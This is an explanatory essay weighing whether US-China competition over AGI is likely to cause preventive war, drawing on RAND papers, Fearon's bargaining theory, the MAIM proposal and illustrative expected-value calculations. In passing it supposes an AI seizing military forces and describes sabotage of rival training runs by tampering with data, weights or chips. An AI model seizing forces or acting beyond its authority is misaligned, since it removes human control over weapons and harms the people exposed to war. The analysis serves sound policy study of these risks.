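# The case that AGI competition is unlikely to produce preventive war

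## What a preventive war over AGI would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Several American companies openly aim to build it, and China is the other leading country in the field. Such a system could do the work of engineers, scientists and military planners, so some strategists expect the first state with AGI to pull far ahead of the rest. A state that was losing the race might then attack while it still could, or one that was winning might attack to keep its lead. Strategists and AI researchers disagree about how likely either attack is, partly because of the words they use.

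Definitions of "AGI" vary. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, use roughly the definition above. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, adds in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that an AGI must be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own. This matters because an AI that could do AI research might build a better successor, which might do the same, until the result was superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence could be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice.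 Much of the fear of war comes from fear of superintelligence, or of how quickly AGI could lead to it.

Rivals would fear a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish such a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance". A state with subnuclear dominance could wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still have to worry about the rival's missiles. Nobody knows whether AI could give a state more than subnuclear dominance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, but point out that foreign governments could act on the fear of one anyway.

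### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A preventive attack responds to a more distant danger. Leaders expect the balance of power to shift against them and use force or sabotage to stop it, as Israel did when it bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, in 1981. According to *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan et al., 2006), states preempt because they want to strike first rather than second, while they launch preventive attacks because they want to fight sooner rather than later.

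Preventive war is a narrower term than preventive attack. It means a war that a state starts because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. The usual modern example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. A preventive attack doesn't always lead to war, and Israel's raid on Osirak did not start one with Iraq. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues also includes cyberattacks, assassinations and psychological warfare under "preventive attack", a definition he acknowledges is loose.

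The difference between preventive and preemptive matters in law, because a state may strike preemptively in self-defence but usually may not strike preventively. Politicians have blurred the distinction. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the George W. Bush administration used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were still some way off. Writers on AI also mix the two terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" but describes preventive war throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues write of both "preventive sabotage" and a project "vulnerable to preemptive attack". Bombing a data centre because a rival is training a powerful model there would be preventive, since no enemy attack is about to begin. It would be preemptive if the rival already had the model and seemed about to use it for a strike.

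### Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

War is costly for both sides, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one partly because of what scholars in his field call the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can try to avoid an attack by promising to keep behaving modestly. But once it is strong, it will be able to demand more and have good reason to, and no court or police force stands above states to hold it to its word. Its rival can foresee this, so it has to compare a war at today's odds with a long peace on terms that the rising state will set. War today looks better if the power the rival expects to lose is large enough relative to the cost of fighting.

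This kind of war can start without either state being greedy or mistaken. The declining state need not expect an invasion; it fears "the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's phrase. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russian military power grow and worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising to hold back, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. He is cautious about how much this explains, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way, and the fear of decline made them more willing to gamble on it.

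AGI could make such promises even harder to believe. A state has reason to keep a promise when breaking it would leave it worse off, and Patell and Guest observe that a penalty that looks severe now might look trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders also leave office, or begin to want things that were previously out of reach. The other side of Fearon's comparison is the damage from fighting. Between nuclear powers that damage is about as great as it can be, and much of the argument over AGI is about whether any loss of power could be large enough to outweigh it.

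### The United States, China and the second strike

The states that matter most are the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues place both at the forefront of AI development, though analysts disagree about the size of the American lead. Private companies build the leading American models, while Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled. This difference may matter less to a rival than it does at home. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

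A war over Taiwan could be hard to classify, because China claims the island and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. If the two powers fought over Taiwan's status and one bombed the other's data centres, that would not be a preventive war over AGI, since fear of AI would not have started it. But the motives could easily mix. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

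Nuclear weapons enter the argument mainly through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. States keep it by putting some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, which an attacker cannot be sure of finding. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a compact formula for the effect. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it, and let D be the damage that retaliation does if the strike fails. Setting aside a fixed cost, the attacker breaks even only if success is worth

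(1 − π) × D / π.

With a 90 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth at least a ninth of the damage from failure. At 50 percent it has to equal the damage, and at 10 percent it has to be nine times as great. As the chance of success falls towards zero, the required prize grows without limit. A secure second strike makes a nuclear first strike so unattractive because it leaves little chance of success, which is why some strategists are alarmed that AI might one day find nuclear-armed submarines.

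The formula concerns an attempt to disarm a nuclear power and applies much less to a hacker who corrupts a training run. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese arsenals may strongly discourage large attacks on either country's AI facilities, but he is certain that attacks below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody can say in advance exactly where that threshold lies.

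### Sabotage, limited strikes and general war

Writers often fail to distinguish between covert sabotage, a limited strike on data centres or chip plants, and general war. A person could reasonably give very different odds for each, so it is a mistake to ask only whether AGI will lead to "an attack".

Covert sabotage is the cheapest option. Hendrycks and colleagues describe insiders who tamper with training data or with a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and hackers who make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the victim might never learn of the attack. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation do little to stop an attacker who expects to stay hidden, but adds that an attack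 small enough to hide may not achieve much. Calling sabotage unlikely is therefore a bold claim, because it means that intelligence services with a strong motive will either leave a rival's most important projects alone or try to get in and fail. Someone who thinks a war over AGI is very unlikely can still expect sabotage.

A limited strike is an open attack, by missile or visibly destructive cyberattack, only on data centres, the power stations that supply them or the plants that make their chips. Mueller presumes that no state could use bombs or missiles against the United States without Americans knowing who did it. For such a strike, "unlikely" is a judgement about how leaders would weigh the victim's response. By Mueller's account, crippling the American AI industry from the air would also take more than a few "low-casualty pinpricks", so a strike small enough to stay limited might be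 too small to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues include strikes on data centres among the options but think they would probably be unnecessary, given the other ways to disable a project.

General war means large-scale fighting between the two countries' armed forces, possibly including the use of nuclear weapons. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind of conflict to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Even if such a war is unlikely, the risk may still be too high to accept. The risk also depends partly on the lesser attacks, since these can escalate. To use invented figures, if there were a one-in-ten chance of a limited strike over some period, and one such strike in ten led to general war, that route alone would give a one-in-a-hundred chance of general war.

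Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that preventive war is relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The paper, later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, now makes that comparison for preventive attacks instead of preventive war, but "low" still refers to the probability of war. Neither summary describes the probability of sabotage as low.

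### How the debate developed

Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the idea that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and for the observation that states have gone to war before when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. The idea of a race had official backing by 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

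In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang replied that China would not wait for such a project to succeed. They proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which holds that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that this threat deters such bids. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI, so the paper drew attention well beyond scholars of strategy. One response, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from RAND's initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, recommended mutual restraint instead of threats of preventive war.

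Burdette and Demelash's working paper followed in May 2025. In September, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania published the volume by Kreps and colleagues, whose contributors disagreed with one another. Fearon argued there that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Miles Brundage warned that a state that believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

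Much of the work in 2026 has been about policy. In February, Patell and Guest asked how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. In April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urged the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand trouble, whoever was ahead. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory to model the race between the United States and China. By October, Rendall and colleagues were giving reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war, though they allowed that leaders might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Estimates still vary widely. When Patell and Guest surveyed them, they put Hendrycks and his co-authors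 at the high extreme and Burdette and his co-authors at the low extreme.

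## The case that such a war is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash think preventive war over AGI is improbable even if rapid progress continues and AGI could radically change the balance of power. A leader would have to accept several demanding claims at once before attacking another great power seemed a sensible response, and most of the sceptics' arguments are reasons to doubt that any leader will accept all of them.

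### What a leader would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by launching it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. In *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) quotes these variables from the revised version of the paper.

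A power shift creates pressure to attack if it is large and would leave a state "vulnerable to predation by a hostile rival". Falling behind a friendly country, or one that could do little with its lead, is mainly an economic problem. An attack over AGI is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the first state's lead to last. A leader who lacks any one of these expectations has less reason to fight. Clark points out, for instance, that if economies and armed forces take up AI slowly, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

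Mueller made a similar assumption in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that the major economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to absorb it. His forecast of the date looks less safe than it did in 2025. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly. Many people now expect it within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. But the risk of war depends more on how long absorption takes than on when AGI arrives, because a rival can use those years to respond.

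States are also less likely to attack if they doubt the attack would work. Destroying a data centre delays a programme, but the researchers keep their knowledge, and copies of the model may exist elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues doubt that eliminating a rival's AI programme would be feasible, and think it unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. The defender can also make its programme harder to destroy. If the path to AGI runs through ever-larger data centres, Burdette and Demelash recommend making them "dispersed, hardened, and redundant", so that the programme does not depend on a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller build their strategy on the same idea. Its weakness, which Mueller acknowledges, is that an AI industry has many points of attack, and an enemy can choose an unprotected one. Protection also costs money up front and can slow the work, which a country in a race will resent.

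Burdette and Demelash argue that before leaders would "roll the iron dice", they would have to expect a decisive and irrevocable shift that left them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this shift "while avoiding escalation to a general war that could guarantee the same fate". The second condition is harder to meet against a nuclear power, because an attack could bring about the destruction it was meant to prevent.

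The remaining variable, inevitability, concerns what a leader expects to happen without an attack. In Fearon's account, this is a peace on the rising state's terms. Burdette and Demelash include both the expectation of excessive demands and the expectation of a later war. A leader who expects either can consider an attack extremely risky and still prefer it to waiting.

Clark draws a less comforting conclusion from the same paper. In the newsletter, Clark answers the question of whether the race for advanced AI will make war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", and argues that the future of conflict over AI depends largely on whether national leaders become convinced of AGI's importance. This is compatible with a low overall probability of war, but it shows how much that estimate depends on assumptions about what leaders will believe. Burdette and Demelash's summary doesn't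 give the probability as a number. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought policymakers were likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, yet they also quote President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That slogan is far from a decision to bomb anyone, but it makes it harder to assume that leaders will be indifferent to AI.

### Why a monopolist might be likelier to attack

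Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely than an attack to prevent one, although most of the worry about preventive war concerns the state that is losing. By their reasoning, if the United States reached AGI first, an American strike on a Chinese project about to catch up would have been more likely than a Chinese strike on an American project about to succeed.

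Their four variables help explain why. Before AGI exists, the state that is behind has only a forecast of what it will do. It would be risking a great war over a machine that may not work, may arrive late or may matter less than its builders hope. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so it can judge much better what a rival would gain from it. It may also have, or believe it has, better cyberweapons, better intelligence about the rival's laboratories and better defences against retaliation. Mueller lists hubris and perceived invincibility among the states of mind that could make leaders more interested in using force, and AGI seems well suited to producing both.

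The state that is behind faces worse odds. It would have to attack the stronger side, and if the attack failed, it would have made an enemy of a country about to become much more powerful. Mueller suggests that China might instead choose to be a fast follower, letting a rival invent first and then copying and deploying quickly. Beijing would then want to steal American research and have little reason to destroy it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI owned by a private company. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect any decisive American advantage to be temporary, in which case it would only need to hold out until the advantage ended.

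However, the weaker state has more to lose. It could lose its independence if it fails to prevent a monopoly, while a state that fails to preserve its monopoly goes back to having an equal, as it had before. The weaker state could therefore be desperate enough to take a gamble that the stronger one has no need to take. The finding holds only if the monopolist's better knowledge and means outweigh its smaller stake. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about how leaders think, and it compares two probabilities that Burdette and Demelash presumably both regard as small.

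The ease of copying AGI also affects the two states in opposite ways. If copying is easy, the state that is behind can wait, but the leader expects to lose its monopoly and has more reason to strike. If copying is very hard, the leader is safe without a war, but its rival faces permanent inferiority and has more reason to strike. Sceptics rightly cite the prospect of fast following as a reason for China not to attack, but it may also make an American attack more likely, which would offset part of the reduction in risk. Both states have less reason to strike only when copying is so easy that the knowledge has already spread and no target is worth attacking.

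### A motive and a failure of deterrence

Mueller breaks down the path to war differently, arguing that competition over AI will cause more wars only if two things happen. First, some mixture of insecurity, hubris, perceived invincibility, hatred or confusion must make national leaders more interested in using force than they were before. Then deterrence must fail, meaning that they decide force is a good idea despite what they believe about its consequences and risks. To argue that war is unlikely, one therefore needs to show only that one of these conditions is unlikely to be met.

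Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, but some of the motives he lists could lead to war in other ways. Leaders who thought AI had made them invincible, for example, might start a war of conquest. In July 2025, he and Burdette surveyed the possible paths with their RAND colleagues Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

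Rendall and colleagues describe more of these routes to war. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who is stronger and both expect to win. A hidden cyberattack could weaken one of them without its knowledge before it entered a confrontation. Automated weapons could leave less time to think in a crisis. Mueller sets aside a further possibility, that AI might seize military forces and start a war by itself, as unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. Someone could accept all the sceptics' arguments about preventive war and still worry about any of these risks.

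Six arguments, which work in different ways, make up most of the case that preventive war in particular is unlikely. One is that gradual progress would weaken the motive for war, because states have less to fear if the gap between the leading states opens slowly or never becomes very wide.

The risk of nuclear war is usually cited as a deterrent, since an attacker has to fear retaliation, but it also affects the motive for attacking. Fearon concludes, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear state. If he is right, China's missiles both deter attacks on China and give China less reason to attack, because it could fall behind in AI without falling under American control.

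Trade works mostly through deterrence, because a state that bombs its customers and suppliers harms its own economy. Uncertainty can weaken the motive for war, if a state doubts that AGI would be ruinous, and strengthen deterrence, if it doubts that an attack would succeed. Patell and Guest write that an adversary might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use it to threaten the adversary's survival. They suggest that modest reassurance on the last point might be enough to keep a doubtful rival from going to war.

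A leader who is willing in principle to attack may still lack a trigger, because there may be no day when attacking is clearly better than waiting another month. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress towards AGI with any precision, which would make such a day hard to recognise. A further argument is that even a state frightened enough to have a motive for war will steal, copy or sabotage first.

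Arguments about motive are more useful to the sceptic than arguments about deterrence, because a state with no wish to stop its rival will not launch even a small attack. Deterrence works only against attacks that carry a serious risk of failure or punishment. Mueller makes this point about defences, arguing that even a minuscule chance of success gives an attacker little reason to refrain if it loses almost nothing by trying. Some attacks on AI meet that condition.

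Mueller's scheme also rests on his stated assumption that wars do not start by accident, and he considers the historical evidence for this strong. Someone who disagreed would want to add another way for war to start, in which neither government ever decides that fighting is a good idea.

### The decision in numbers

A simple inequality shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration with invented figures, and it comes from none of the works discussed above. An attack pays only if

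e × p × L > c + q × N.

On the left, e is the share of the threat that the attack would remove, p is the chance that the rival's AGI would prove ruinous, and L is the loss if it did. On the right, c is the direct loss from attacking, q is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and N is the loss from such a war. The left side is therefore the expected loss that the attack averts, and the right side is the expected loss that it causes.

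Suppose a leader considers ruin by a rival's AGI just as bad as nuclear war and scores both at 100. If attacking brings direct losses of 2 and a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, the expected loss from attacking is 2 + 0.1 × 100, or 12.

A calm leader thinks that an attack would remove 30 percent of the threat and that the rival's AGI has a 20 percent chance of being ruinous. The attack would then avert 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6 units of harm, which is half the harm it would cause, so the leader does not attack. An alarmed leader puts the same two figures at 80 and 50 percent, so the attack would avert 40 units, more than three times the harm it would cause. The two cases differ only in what the leaders believe about AGI and their own ability to stop it, while the assumptions about weapons, trade and the damage from a nuclear war are the same.

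Changing either of two assumptions alone would also reverse the conclusion that an attack isn't worthwhile. If the chance of ruin rises to 50 percent, the attack averts 15. If the attack's effectiveness rises to 80 percent, it averts 16.

A rival's AGI would be ruinous only if three things that Patell and Guest doubt are all true: a decisive advantage is possible, the rival gets it, and the rival uses it. A leader who gives each step a 60 percent chance, assuming the one before, would put the chance of ruin at about 22 percent. At 80 percent for each step, it would be about 51 percent. A few worrying intelligence reports could move a government from the first estimate to the second without it feeling that it had changed its mind about anything fundamental.

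The risk of nuclear war is the estimate that best supports the sceptics. If it were 20 percent instead of ten, the expected loss from attacking would be 22, and neither of the single changes would be enough to make an attack worthwhile. But the alarmed leader would still attack at any risk of nuclear war below 38 percent, while the calm leader would attack only if the risk were under 4 percent. People who say that nobody would accept a serious risk of nuclear war usually have someone like the calm leader in mind.

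Direct losses from attacking matter only when the decision is close. If lost trade raised the attacker's total losses from 12 to 17, that would be enough to restrain a leader who had become alarmed about only one of the two things, but it would make no difference to a leader alarmed about both.

Scoring defeat in the AI race as high as nuclear war was generous to the case for attacking. If a leader thought of defeat as living in a richer country's shadow and scored it at 30, even the alarmed leader's attack would avert an expected loss of only 12 (0.8 × 0.5 × 30) and would exactly break even. Fearon's argument about the limits of coercion is important because it lowers the estimated loss from defeat, however likely defeat is.

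The same arithmetic can reproduce Burdette and Demelash's asymmetry. A state that already has AGI might score the loss of its monopoly at only 40. If it expects an attack to be 70 percent effective at stopping its rival, and sees a 50 percent chance that the rival would otherwise end the monopoly, attacking averts an expected loss of 14 and causes a loss of 12. The calm state that was trying to prevent a monopoly had far more at stake, yet it calculated that attacking would leave it worse off.

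Only the nuclear risk that an attack adds counts against it, so attacking looks less harmful to a leader who thinks nuclear war could happen anyway. Suppose the calm leader sees a 7 percent chance of nuclear war with the rival even without an attack, perhaps over Taiwan, and thinks an attack would raise it to 10 percent. The attack then adds only three points of risk, and its expected harm falls from 12 to 5. That is less than the 6 it still averts, so the leader now has reason to attack. A bad relationship between two states can therefore make an AI race much more dangerous even if nobody's expectations of AI have changed.

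An attack that passes this test may still not be the best choice, because the inequality compares attacking only with doing nothing. For the alarmed leader, an open attack averts a loss of 40 and causes a loss of 12, a net gain of 28. If covert sabotage removed 60 percent of the threat, with direct losses of 1 and a one percent chance of nuclear war, it would avert a loss of 30 and cause a loss of 2, for the same net gain of 28. Any sabotage that removed more of the threat with the same losses would be better than an open attack. The calm leader, who would lose by attacking openly, would gain 10 from sabotage that removed 60 percent of the threat.

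Real leaders don't decide by calculating expected value, and some would refuse to risk nuclear war whatever the result. Others might accept worse odds for fear of being remembered for letting their country fall behind. Still, the example identifies the beliefs that matter most, which are that AGI will be ruinous and that force can stop it.

### Why six arguments are not six separate safeguards

Even if war would require all six arguments to fail, the chance of that cannot be calculated by multiplying their separate chances of failing, because they clearly do not fail independently. If each had an even chance of failing, multiplying would give one in 64, or less than 2 percent.

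An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors to themselves, could undermine all six arguments at once if a rival government could see it happening. Progress would no longer be gradual, much of the doubt about AGI's importance would disappear, and the explosion itself would be the missing trigger. Lost trade would look trivial next to the stakes, slow methods such as copying might seem hopeless, and leaders might begin to wonder how long their nuclear deterrent would last. Rendall and colleagues find war over AI hard to imagine in ordinary circumstances, but they think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through such a process. If an event that defeated all six arguments together had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance of their all failing would be at least 10 percent, more than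 six times the figure that multiplication gave.

The arguments also overlap when they hold. Fear of retaliation and fear of losing trade both discourage an attack, and once a state is deterred, further reasons not to attack add little safety. Slow progress and the lack of a trigger are largely the same fact, because a capability that develops in small steps offers no obvious moment to strike.

The sceptic would benefit most from an argument that holds even during an intelligence explosion, and nuclear deterrence is the best candidate. Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures available to a well-prepared nuclear state. If so, states would be wrong to fear conquest or to hope they could attack safely, however fast AI was improving. But leaders would still have to believe this in the middle of an explosion.

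## The case that the danger is serious

People who fear a preventive war over AGI mostly agree with the sceptics about what a leader would have to believe before attacking. But they think leaders could easily come to believe it, because prominent people in the AI industry already say much of it in public. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so public statements like this would be enough to alarm officials in Moscow and Beijing.

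### Four things AGI might do for its owner

In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (July 2025), Mueller sorted the advantages that enthusiasts expect from AGI into four capabilities, which he lists again in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He calls them hypothetical and attributes them to AGI's advocates:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot protect themselves against
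- strategic defences that make their owner invulnerable, above all to a large nuclear strike
- economic growth so explosive that it changes the distribution of power between states
- tools for controlling information that can manipulate and "reprogram" a rival's political system

A leader has to believe in only one of these four to feel pressure to act, and each would frighten a nuclear state for a different reason. A rival with unstoppable offensive power might destroy the state's missiles before it could launch them. A rival with a perfect defence could stop the missiles after launch, so they would no longer deter it. Explosive growth would leave the missiles in working order but bring back the commitment problem, and the slower state would face worse terms every year. Control of information could let a rival bring down a government through an influence campaign without touching its arsenal,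 and there might be no moment when retaliation made sense.

Fearon doubts that AGI would let its owner coerce a nuclear state. He argues that neither new weapons nor a more productive economy gives a state control of foreign territory or governments. He calls the idea of AGI persuading huge majorities to share its owner's opinions "fanciful", and expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful instead. But a state can attack because it fears a capability that its rival will never have. Mueller studied past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, RAND's bilingual notice of his paper, reports his conclusion that the periods before and after AGI's arrival could both be dangerous. Doubt about what AGI can do might restrain leaders, but he thinks it might also add to the pressure on them.

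### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang look at the race from the position of the state that is behind. Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence that it alone will control. If it succeeds, China's survival is threatened by a rival with vastly more powerful AI. If it loses control of the system, the system itself is the threat. China therefore has reason to stop the project, however competent American engineers are and however well-meaning American leaders are.

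They then argue, in a passage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reproduces, that superpowers in this position "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will disable threatening projects before a rival can use a superintelligence against them. They think disabling a project would be fairly easy, and that a state could begin with covert sabotage and use more force only if that failed.

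A government that expects its rivals to wreck an AI project has little reason to start it. If every leading state expects this, none will try to gain sole control of advanced AI, and none will have to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, and they want governments to make it more stable.

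The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Two states under mutual assured destruction are at peace if neither does anything, whereas under MAIM both keep improving their AI and each has to keep deciding whether the other has gone too far. *Promoting Stability* describes the arrangement as "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction", with a relentless danger of attack. Sabotaging a data centre is also much less suicidal than launching nuclear missiles, which makes the threat easier to believe but also makes states more likely to carry it out.

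### Three claims that all have to hold

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates MAIM as three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that this expectation will lead China to attack American AI development. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war. Delaney makes the United States the leader only for simplicity. The argument would also work with the roles reversed, or with Russia in China's place. Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it has little hope of competing in AI.

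China may never come to expect such a loss, which Delaney defines as either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. Even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal. China can isolate its command systems from outside networks, and a more exotic attack, such as tiny drones that block missile launchers, could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even if Chinese spies learned exactly what American laboratories were doing, their government might not realise what it would lead to. Delaney still puts the chance that China will come to expect such a loss at about 70 percent, because China's understanding should improve as AI does.

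Even if China expects the worst, it might not attack. Delaney puts the chance that it would at about 60 percent, counting only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. The main reason to expect attacks is that governments will take great risks to keep their independence, and it is hard to think of an American promise that would still bind a dominant United States. One partial remedy would be to build American models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule, but Washington may not want to accept that limit. A dominant United States might also leave China alone because subduing it would be costly even if victory were certain. China has other reasons to hold back, including fear of retaliation, hope of catching up and the lack of a clear red line.

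Whether the United States would back down matters most for the risk of war. Delaney thinks American voters care less about dominating the world than about avoiding nuclear war, at least once they see it as a real possibility. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would make a bargain easier for Washington to accept. But China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. They might move AI training to hardened underground sites and continue, or hawks might persuade them that compromise was weakness. Delaney again puts the probability at about 60 percent.

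Multiplying the three estimates gives Delaney roughly a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. The same estimates also give a more worrying figure, which Delaney does not calculate. The chance that China expects ruin and also mounts an effective attack is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. If the United States refuses to back down in 40 percent of those cases, there is about a 17 percent chance that China mounts a damaging attack and the United States does not back down. Many of these attacks would be cyberattacks, and refusing to back down need not mean going to war. The figure would also be lower if China could foresee a fierce response, because it would attack less often. But a deterrence scheme that fails because the United States will not back down after an attack is much more dangerous than one that fails because China never felt threatened.

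Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that governments should encourage it. Someone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not give them the very best cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and interfere without missiles. Someone who wants the United States to race ahead should harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Supporters of MAIM need AI facilities to stay vulnerable, whereas Burdette and Demelash hope to prevent attacks by making them hard to destroy.

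### The Manhattan Trap

In a paper published three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, Katzke and Futerman reply to people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition beat the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. With better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is weak evidence about whether a technological lead could overcome them.

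The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the first state that built it, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't argue for either premise, but they point out that China can reason from them too. If the United States cannot safely let China build superintelligence first, then China cannot safely let the United States do so, and it has reason to attack if it is losing the race.

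Nuclear deterrence might not prevent a Chinese attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a full-scale American nuclear response would be about as bad for China as American superintelligence. But China might expect that a limited attack by hackers or conventional missiles wouldn't lead to nuclear war, because the United States would want to avoid one too. If China's government saw American superintelligence as a certain catastrophe, it might accept the risk of a nuclear one. It would only have to damage the American programme enough to remove the American lead. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which states that had fallen behind regularly entered direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about governments, because the players faced no real losses.

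Better security could make preventive war more likely. The United States cannot win the race by a wide margin unless it stops China from copying its research, but doing so gives China more reason to use force. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, which would make it easier to bomb.

Katzke and Futerman give three conditions, any one of which would allow the United States to race without a significant risk of war between great powers. They think each condition either defeats the purpose of racing or is unlikely to hold:

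- China and Russia might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The United States might hide how close it was to success. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that an attack was not worth the risk. That would require a very close race, which would leave the United States no spare time to make its system safe.

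The argument works well against its intended target, people who want to race for a decisive advantage, because they have to explain why a rival would not try to stop them. It is less effective against the sceptics, who doubt the premise about a decisive advantage. It also depends on attacks succeeding. A state that cares only about survival gains nothing from an attack that delays its rival by a few months and makes it a furious enemy.

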